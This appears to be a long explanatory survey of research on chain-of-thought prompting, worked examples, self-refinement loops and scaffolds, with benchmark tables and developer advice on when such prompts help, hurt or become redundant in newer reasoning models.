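Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On the other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8 percent with chain-of-thought and 56.1 percent without it.

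They then ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks themselves. They checked that direct answers began within about the first 60 characters of the output, which leaves little room for unrequested reasoning. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with no examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Task | Direct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 35.2 | 73.3 | 38.1 |
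| GSM8K | School word problems | 58.8 | 95.8 | 37.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed logic and language tasks | 64.5 | 84.6 | 20.1 |
| FOLIO | Logical deduction in plain English | 62.6 | 79.8 | 17.2 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | 70.8 | 87.6 | 16.8 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 83.4 | 87.5 | 4.1 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 86.5 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 95.5 | 95.9 | 0.4 |
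| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need background facts | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 |

Some of the FOLIO gain may come from formatting, because the program could not read 12.3 percent of GPT-4o's direct answers. On GPQA, another of the 20 benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 23.7 percent with chain-of-thought and 25.9 percent without. Both scores are about what guessing among four options would give, so they don't show whether chain-of-thought helps or hurts.

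Because MMLU covers many subjects, Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict which questions benefit from chain-of-thought. The best predictor they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's response. For GPT-4o, about 10 percent of MMLU questions met this condition, and they contributed 2.4 points of its 4.2-point gain. That works out to a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

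According to the paper's summary, almost all of the benefit on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign, but the share varies by model. These questions account for 94 percent of the gain with Llama 3.1 70B, 58 percent with GPT-4o and only 10 percent with the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The pattern is clearer on MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, where they account for 17.1 points of GPT-4o's 17.7-point gain.

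Chain-of-thought sometimes helps outside mathematics and logic too. Sprague and colleagues made 182 comparisons of a model with and without it on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, and 59 showed a significant improvement after a strict correction for the number of tests. Nearly half of those 59 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, and many of the others were on StrategyQA and MuSR, which were designed to require several steps. In a test of free-form writing, the model planned its response first and a judge graded only the response. With planning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of good answers rose from 79.3 to 91.4 percent, while Qwen2-7B's fell from 69.9 to 46.2 percent.

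In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit and colleagues (2024) were more favorable about transfer and concluded that the gains were robust. They tested six models from early 2023 on 198 questions about common sense, science and medicine, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4 from 0.71 to 0.80, but the average over all six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, well within the margin of error. By dataset, the largest change was on StrategyQA, from 0.24 to 0.46, and the score fell slightly on one of the two medical exams. These results are closer to Sprague and colleagues' finding than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

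### Setting up a problem and working it out

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of a solution benefits from written steps. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people at an event and Kelly says this is 20 percent too high. The model has to turn the story into an expression, 48 / 1.2, and then calculate the answer, 40. Sprague and colleagues call these stages planning and execution.

The experiment separated them by having the model first write a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for deduction. The model then either answered immediately from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter or a theorem prover worked out the answer from the plan instead. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in percent. ContextHub is a set of logic problems.

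| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub, deduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then step-by-step answer | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then external solver | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan scored 6.5 points higher than answering directly, and chain-of-thought scored 61.4 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the calculation. This fits the error counts for step-back prompting in physics, where most errors came after the model had found the right principle.

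The solver did much better than chain-of-thought on GSM-Hard, whose large numbers make calculation harder, and on ContextHub. It did slightly worse on GSM8K and clearly worse on FOLIO, where 25.1 percent of the model's plans would not run and were replaced with random guesses for scoring. A solver needs valid input from the model, so a developer should count the plans that fail to run before choosing between a solver and chain-of-thought.

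These results suggest that chain-of-thought will probably help in a new domain if a person could write a program that solves the task once the facts are in the right form, though a tool may help more. The expected gain is small when nobody could write such a program, as with most questions of taste or everyday knowledge.

### Worked examples on planning puzzles

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a prompt with worked examples teaches the model a procedure that it can then use on larger problems. The tests used Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges blocks one at a time to reach a target arrangement. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

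The examples in the prompts varied in generality. The most general described the state before and after each move and explained why the move was legal, which would suit any planning problem. Another set showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the target. The narrowest covered only the easy version. The examples used small stacks, while the 261 test problems had 3 to 20 blocks. The table gives the percentage solved.

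| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples for the easy version only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest prompt gave a substantial improvement, but their figures are more favorable to the method. The general Blocksworld prompt came within 8 points of the narrow one on both GPT-4 models and beat it by more than 12 on Claude 3 Opus. Advice that applied to any planning problem failed to transfer, and the bare phrase "Let's think step by step" was almost as useless.

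Problem size was a more serious limit. Accuracy fell steeply once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure stayed the same. An ordinary planning program solves all of these problems.

The same thing happened on most of the simpler puzzles from the early chain-of-thought papers. GPT-4-Turbo joined the last letters of a list of words correctly 10.0 percent of the time without reasoning and 51.1 percent with worked examples. This advantage disappeared as the lists grew, and answers for long lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The coin puzzle was the exception. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to 30 flips, but that puzzle can be solved with the counting shortcut described earlier.

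One explanation is that small errors build up over a long chain. Stechly and colleagues tested this by giving five models all 118 single-digit sums that could occur as one step of their arithmetic puzzle. Every model got all of them right, yet accuracy collapsed on long expressions. The researchers infer that the models had not learned the procedure from the examples, but this doesn't quite follow, because a model can get every sum right and still drop a bracket when copying the rest of the expression.

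*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) gives two more reasons specific to planning. A chain of thought encourages the model to go straight from start to finish, but many plans require trying a route and going back. Models also lost track of where the blocks were as they carried out a plan.

Researchers have found mixed results for the reasoning models they have tested on puzzles like these, although training to explore and backtrack should help such models do better. Qwen3-32B did much worse on the rotation puzzle as the number of rotations grew. Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the models had tokens left.

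*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) reports much better results with sixteen open models, most of them small. Each problem is a chain of rules of the form "if A then B", with random names. Given that the first statement holds, the model must decide whether the last one does. Most of the models, including some not trained for reasoning, stayed nearly perfect up to 128 links.

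However, the correct answer in that part of the test was always "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would also score perfectly. Islam and colleagues then added a premise that contradicted a step in the middle of the chain, which made "Indeterminate" the expected answer. The models without reasoning training scored almost zero, as a model that always answered "True" would. Reasoning models did better but were unreliable. The prompt did not specify what to answer when premises conflict, so some of their errors may reflect a different reading of the options.

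All of these models are well behind the best models of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how large a puzzle a current model can solve. They are more useful as a reason to test a prompt on problems of the size users will submit.

### Models trained from scratch

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so it is hard to find out whether a task is new to a model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation, rotation, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, shifting, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

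The models wrote the whole chain correctly every time on combinations that had appeared in training. When the researchers trained them on every combination except two shifts in a row and tested them on that one, the models always got the first step right but reached the correct final answer only 0.01 percent of the time. They apparently carried out the first shift and then continued with a more familiar operation.

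The opposite error also occurred. Models trained only to rotate and then shift were tested on shifting and then rotating. Every time, they reached the right answer through the wrong intermediate string. For APPLE, they would write NCCYR instead of PPLEA, but both lead to CCYRN because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. In both tests, the written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

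Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Zhao, Tan and colleagues saw the same trends in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B after further training on the puzzles.

They support the experiments with a theorem. If the error on each problem is between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

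expected test error ≤ average training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance between training and test problems, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is only an upper limit on the error. With B = 1, the middle term reaches 1 when Δ is 0.5, and an error can never exceed 1 anyway. For an entirely new combination, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows the models to fail but does not predict that they will.

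Training a model on only two operations on short strings does little to teach it to recombine what it learns, whereas commercial models are trained on billions of varied documents. Zhao, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may not capture natural language, and that they cannot measure how far a real question is from a commercial model's training data. Their experiments therefore show that written steps can fail to generalize, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

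The failure was also easy to repair. The models learned the new combination quickly once it made up about 1.5 in every 10,000 training examples. This repair used training rather than prompting, but it suggests looking for a few examples from the new domain before giving up on a method.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, chain-of-thought prompting does worse than asking for a direct answer. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, where experiments have found that people sometimes perform worse when they put their thoughts into words.

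In one task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model gets 15 valid strings and must classify a new one as valid or invalid. Each invalid string differs from a valid one by a single letter. Random guessing is right half the time. Liu, Geng and colleagues made 4,400 of these problems from 100 sets of rules.

| Model | Direct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
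| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |

On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent when answering directly, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent. This 36.3-point drop is the paper's headline figure, but GPT-4o's smaller drop of 23 points is better evidence. The larger drop compares two different models, so the reasoning may not be responsible for all of it. The subset may also have suited GPT-4o unusually well, since it scored only 87.5 percent on the full set.

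Chain-of-thought also made all six vision models worse at recognizing a face among others that fit the same description. With it, models needed up to 331 percent more rounds to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions. In three other tasks that people find harder when they think aloud, the models were not consistently worse, and reasoning usually helped them spot logical inconsistencies. Evidence that thinking aloud hurts people on a task is therefore a reason to test chain-of-thought on it, but not enough to assume that models will do worse too.

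*The Curse of CoT* (2025) found a similar loss when models had to infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. The models struggled to put the pattern into words, and the text they wrote while trying separated the examples from the answer, which made it harder to use the pattern without stating it. Models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary models answering directly, and used much more compute.

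Reasoning can also make a model worse at following strict instructions. If a user asks for exactly three sentences with no commas, the model may reason well about the subject but break the format. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In tests on small models, attention to the words stating the requirements fell more when reasoning made the result worse. But *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites work in which training a model to write thoughts before its answer improved how well it followed general instructions.

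Results for newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on letter-level tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, with reasoning mode on and off. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off, scoring 89.9 percent when given one example, while Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on the tasks it had nearly mastered. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt performance on some trick questions where the model's first answer was right.

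*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models failed more often when they deliberated longer about what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the long reasoning and the failures, but limiting reasoning tokens improved results, so the extra length probably did some harm. Models also worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Having them reason first and then match the result to the options reduced this problem.

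### Noticing a failed transfer on a small sample

A developer can often find out why a prompt is failing in a new domain by reading about 30 outputs, because each of the main causes leaves a recognizable sign. A fault that affects 10 percent of outputs has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once among 30. Measuring how much the prompt improves results requires a larger test.

**The task has no steps to write down.** Recognizing a face or choosing a category may take a single judgment. In its chain of thought, the model then restates the question, describes the options and gives an answer, without producing any intermediate result that it uses later. The developer can underline every such result in the sample. If most chains contain none and the direct answers nearly always match those reached with reasoning, the reasoning probably wastes tokens. If the answers often differ and the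 direct ones are more often right, the reasoning is reducing accuracy, as it did with the letter strings.

**The worked examples show a procedure from another domain.** The outputs have the same number of steps as the examples whatever the problem requires, or repeat a step that makes no sense in the new task. The developer can sort the sample by problem size, since a drop in accuracy just beyond the size of the examples suggests that the model is imitating them. The developer can then compare the old examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step" alone and with two or three examples from the new domain. In the early experiments, examples from the wrong subject did far worse on arithmetic than that phrase.

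Step-back prompting assumes that a general principle lies behind the question, but some questions have none. A company may send gift-card refunds to one team and all other refunds to another only because it always has. Asked for a principle, a model will still write one, such as "requests should go to the team best able to resolve them", which applies to every message and so doesn't help choose a team. The sign to look for is nearly identical principles for questions with different answers. The developer can also swap the principles between questions. If the answers stay the same, the principles are not affecting them.

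**If the model cannot recognize errors in the new field,** it approves almost every answer during self-refinement, or objects to right and wrong answers alike. Hebenstreit and colleagues included a prompt that had the model answer, criticize its answer and answer again. The prompt scored 0.49 on average across the six models, the same as asking directly, and slightly below the direct prompt on both medical exams. The differences on individual subjects are too small to rank the subjects, though RefineBench found that unaided refinement helped more in some fields than others.

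To test a critic, the developer can give it 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones without saying which are which. Suppose it objects to 6 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. If the model normally gets 90 percent of answers right, the critic would object to about 3 wrong answers and 22 right ones in every 100. A specialist, a reference document or an automatic check would then give better feedback in that field than another round of self-criticism.

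## Whether the gains carry over to stronger models

A prompt can also stop helping on the same task when the model changes. Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest example, because developers have since trained most models to write out their reasoning without being asked.

### How training absorbed the prompt

Developers first added worked solutions to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good replies to requests. After training on enough of these solutions, a model given only the question about Natalia's clips solves it in steps.

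Reinforcement learning then produced the reasoning models. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes an attempt within a token limit and earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a version of this to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's large open model, to write proofs. Another model graded the proofs, since they have no single final answer to compare. The researchers chose problems that Nemotron had solved in one to three of four trial runs, and it made 16 attempts at each. A model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because all its attempts earn the same reward.

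A model is more often correct when it works in steps, recalls the right formula before using it and rechecks doubtful results, so training strengthens these habits without anyone having to specify how the model should reason. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 began going back over its own steps when trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. Given the gas problem from the step-back section, a reasoning model will typically write down the ideal gas law, substitute the new values and check the result in one call.

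Developers also train models directly on criticism and revision. Before the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of Nemotron on 414,890 examples. Only 58,543 of them showed a proof being written from scratch, while 67,971 showed revisions, 236,360 showed judgments of proofs, and 52,016 showed assessments of how reliable such judgments were.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from developers, partly to keep competitors from training on it. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected that this keeps developers from seeing how the model handled their prompts.

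### What developers now advise

In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells developers not to ask o3, o4-mini and similar models to think step by step. It says the request is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. It also recommends starting without worked examples and adding them only if the task needs them.

OpenAI's advice for later models goes further. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to describe the result they want and leave the method to the model unless the exact method matters. It warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise and narrow the range of approaches the model considers. *Using GPT-6* has no advice on chain-of-thought prompts. Developers instead set a reasoning effort level, and they can't turn reasoning off in two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

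Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a handwritten plan, and suggests chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback when the model's thinking mode is off. On several Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5, thinking is always on. Anthropic favors worked examples more than OpenAI does, because it finds that they also influence how the model reasons in thinking mode. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling that model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal.

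Advice on self-checking depends on the model. Anthropic still suggests asking most Claude models to verify their answers against stated criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked and wastes tokens when told to check again. OpenAI similarly offers a prompt that makes GPT-6 Astra run fewer tests after small code changes. For long tasks on Fable 5, Anthropic prefers a separate checker that doesn't see the earlier conversation, because it tends to do better than self-criticism.

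Anthropic warns in *Extended thinking* that larger thinking budgets bring diminishing returns. OpenAI says a higher effort setting can lower GPT-5.5's quality when instructions conflict or the task has no clear stopping point. The companies give few figures to support this advice, so the independent measurements matter more.

### Smaller gains on graduate-level science

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the 198 GPQA questions from their earlier work on prompt wording. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to "Think step by step." They asked every question 25 times with each prompt. The table gives the change in average accuracy for the six models with published figures.

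| Model | Reasoning model? | Gain from "Think step by step" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 4.4 (could be chance) |
| o4-mini | Yes | 3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

The reasoning models took 20 to 80 percent longer with the step-by-step prompt, which added about 10 to 20 seconds per question. The other models took 35 to 600 percent longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds because their direct answers were quick.

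Even the larger gains overstate what most developers would see, because in the baseline, models were instructed not to reason. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about how to answer, most of the ordinary models wrote a short chain of thought on their own, and asking for one made little difference.

The step-by-step prompt also made some models less consistent. The share of questions answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small drops in reliability can cause this. A model that answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but at 95 percent the chance is only 28 percent. In the model's average score, gains on harder questions can easily outweigh that 4-point drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both its average score and the share of questions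 it answered correctly all 25 times, so the prompt doesn't always reduce consistency.

These reasoning models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and all the questions are multiple choice. Still, we would expect this result if training had already taught the models the behavior the prompt is meant to produce. Step-back prompting showed a similar pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the recommendation test.

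### When worked examples get in the way

A redundant prompt would only waste tokens, but Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that worked examples can also lower accuracy. They tested three small models on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The examples came either from GSM8K's training problems or from the model's own correct solutions. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for each kind of prompt, using between one and 16 examples.

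| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own examples | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| The model's own examples, written with the phrase | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The phrase alone raised Llama's score by 14.1 points, because Llama didn't reliably reason before answering. In one problem, someone spills one of 10 liters of an orange drink that is two-thirds water, then mixes the rest with 15 liters of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 liters of water. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in steps and answered 15. The phrase raised Mathstral's score by only 2.3 points, and the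 GSM8K examples lowered it by at least 9.6.

Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example guides the model to write out its steps, but it also makes the model adopt an unfamiliar style, follow a format and process text unrelated to the question. A model that would otherwise skip the steps gains more from the guidance than it loses to the distraction. A model that already writes good steps unprompted is distracted without gaining from the guidance.

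Examples written by the model itself test this account, since they require no change of style. Mathstral recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy with them. But length could also explain this result. GSM8K's solutions are brief, so a model that imitates them may write fewer steps and do less computation. Terse examples lowered LaMDA's accuracy on the same benchmark in 2022. Separating the two explanations would require varying the style and length of the examples independently.

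The evidence that examples become more harmful as models improve is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Qwen was the most accurate of the three models, but the best GSM8K examples lowered its score by only a point. (Pushkin and colleagues give its best score with such examples as 83.4 percent in their discussion, but their results include 87.6.) Mathstral's specialized training may matter more to its result than its overall strength. All three models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on a single benchmark.

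Part of the apparent benefit of adding more examples came from formatting. When a program graded Qwen's GSM8K answers by looking for the dataset's answer marker, Qwen scored 3.0 percent with one example and 81.1 percent with 16. The one-example score was low because 96.5 percent of the answers lacked the marker. When a further prompt extracted the answers from the same solutions, accuracy was 86.9 percent with one example and 84.5 percent with 16.

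### Refinement loops at the mathematical olympiad

The evidence on refinement, by contrast, suggests that stronger models can gain more from it. Some of the largest gains from scaffolds have come with strong models on very hard problems, and self-refinement's lead on ARC was larger with stronger models.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop from prompts alone and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. It works as follows:

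1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigor and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. A second prompt makes the model act as a grader, which lists critical errors and gaps in the argument without fixing them.
4. The model can review this list and remove mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the proof, which then goes back to the grader.

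The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the grader five times, and starts again from scratch if the errors persist. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of the three models. When the evaluation group MathArena instead had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one, without the loop, Gemini scored 31.6 percent, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent. MathArena later tested the loop at a competition for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7 to 94.5 percent.

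This seems to contradict the 2023 finding that models can't correct their own reasoning. But a proof gives a critic much more to work with than a single number, since the critic can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones. The models also started with few correct solutions, so there were few that revision could make wrong.

Extra computation also explains part of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always ran out while writing the first solution. Step 2 let it use up to 32,768 more. Huang and Yang did not fix the number of loop runs, so their comparison with 32 samples does not hold computation equal.

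Moshkov and colleagues ran a larger loop at the 2026 olympiad, where official graders marked the proofs. They used three versions of Nemotron: the general model, one trained on example proofs and critiques, and one trained with reinforcement learning. The models wrote 384 proofs per problem. The program accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. Otherwise, the models revised the most promising proofs for up to eight rounds. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

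Three of the system's four complete solutions came from the first round, before any refinement. Refinement produced the fourth, worth 7 points. Without it, the system would probably have missed gold. Refinement contributed more on a test set of 30 problems worth 210 points. The table shows the points from accepted proofs, and the last row adds points from the best available proof for each remaining problem.

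| After round | General model | Trained on examples | Reinforcement learning | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 72 | 98 | 82 | 160 |
| 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| 8, with best remaining proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

Training on examples doubled the score in the first round, but by the eighth round the general model scored almost as high as the trained one. For that version, training and the loop could partly replace each other, though the loop still added 77 points after training.

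Each round also added more attempts, so the table doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of extra sampling. In a separate test, Moshkov and colleagues doubled the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256, and its accepted proofs rose by only 5 points, compared with 35 points for a round of 128 revisions in the table. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and acceptance rules, but the gap is large.

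The loop is also safer than ordinary self-refinement because it keeps every earlier proof and never has to replace a good one with a worse revision. The judge can be very strict because a rejected proof can still be revised or submitted, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. In an audit of 300 proofs, requiring all 16 judgments to be favorable accepted 1.1 percent of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of the right ones. Requiring only 14 raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17.0 percent.

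The six olympiad problems took 2.31 billion tokens, which would cost about $46,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. Moshkov and colleagues also found that more elaborate ways of selecting and combining proofs did not improve the final results.

### Training a model to use a loop

If a loop still helps stronger models, developers can train models to get more from it. Wu and colleagues did this with a loop in which the model reasons about a problem, summarizes its main findings in one or two paragraphs, and then starts reasoning again from only the problem and the summary.

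One problem asks for a set of square numbers that uses each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and has the smallest possible sum. The model wrote in its summary that 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 satisfy the condition. In the next round, it began by checking that claim instead of repeating the whole search.

The loop addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning with a token limit. A model trained this way gets no reward for an attempt that runs past the limit, so it tends to stop early even when a harder problem needs more work. If it does continue past the limit, it is working at a length it wasn't trained on, and its text often becomes repetitive. Splitting the work into rounds keeps each piece of reasoning within the length used in training.

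Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to reason from such summaries, with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On a 2025 round of HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40 percent with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70 percent with 512,000. The untrained model improved less with the loop. The trained model also gained more from other scaffolds, even compared with a copy given ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can therefore make a loop more useful even while it makes a prompt redundant.

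### Why one pass may not be enough

Gai and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a model that reasons well would still need a simple loop around it. The model may be able to perform every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure in one pass.

Their example is finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A scaffold can solve this by asking the model only whether a link runs from one given point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks about links from each of them, and stops when it reaches the destination or has no points left to check. This takes at most N² simple lookups for N points, or 10,000 for 100 points.

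A model without the scaffold has to work out the answer from the full map. The theorem is that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for networks of every size, even with the short, logarithmic chains of thought discussed earlier. Like the earlier impossibility results, it depends on an unproved conjecture about fixed-depth circuits.

Gai and colleagues then tried to train the benefit of a scaffold into the model. They recorded scaffolded runs on two tasks, bracket matching and a box-pushing puzzle, and trained a model of the same size to reproduce them. The trained model stayed well below the scaffold's accuracy whatever data they used. Larger models reached that accuracy, and a model of the original size could learn a simpler scaffold.

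On competition mathematics, a scaffold that had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions and combine them in stages scored 43.6 percent with 85 calls. A model of the same size trained on the scaffold's transcripts leveled off near 36 percent in one pass, while a 4-billion-parameter model matched the scaffold's score.

A longer chain of thought can also replace the scaffold. In the modular arithmetic experiment described earlier, Gai and colleagues added a search that sampled 16 possible next steps and kept one approved by a checker that had the correct step. The search helped models that had learned to write only a few steps. A model that wrote 19 or 20 of the 20 steps did equally well with or without the search, and even without it outperformed models with shorter chains that used it.

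The theorem explains why a scaffold could help a reasoning model when a problem requires more steps than fit in a single call, as with Gemini's thinking limit at the olympiad. It doesn't prove that such a model needs a scaffold, because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens.

The number of calls a scaffold needs depends on the model. When Gai and colleagues tried the same method on QED-Nano, a small model trained intensively in olympiad proofs, scaffolds with up to seven calls did not clearly improve results, but one with 40 calls did. A developer who tries only a few calls on a strong model could wrongly conclude that loops no longer help it.

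### Finding out why a gain has shrunk

When a prompt that helped an older model does little for a new one, there are three likely reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | What the results look like | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headroom left | The model gets nearly everything right without the prompt | Use harder questions of the same kind | The gain returns |
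| Behavior already present | Errors remain, but the model reasons much the same way with or without the prompt | Lower the reasoning effort or force a direct answer in the baseline | The gain returns |
| Interference | The prompt breaks many right answers | Remove parts of the prompt | Accuracy rises |

Suppose a new model scores 88 percent on 400 questions with or without a chain-of-thought prompt. At the lowest effort level, the same prompt raises accuracy from 70 to 78 percent. On a harder set at normal effort, the model scores 55 percent either way. The harder set left plenty of room for improvement, so the model probably already reasons step by step at normal effort without the prompt. The developer can drop the prompt and adjust the effort level instead.

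Token counts are another check, even when the provider hides the reasoning. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens with each response. If the model uses thousands of thinking tokens without the prompt and about as many with it, the prompt has probably not changed much.

A prompt can also interfere with a model when the net gain is zero. If it fixes 6 answers and breaks 6, it may be doing nothing, especially if two runs of the old prompt differ by as much. But a prompt that fixes 30 and breaks 30 is affecting the model's answers, and the developer may be able to keep the fixes by finding which part causes the damage. With worked examples, the developer can do this by comparing the full prompt with the phrase alone, with examples in the model's own words, and with the bare question. In Pushkin and colleagues' results, this comparison suggests interference for Mathstral, while Llama's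 14-point gain shows that it still needed the instruction.

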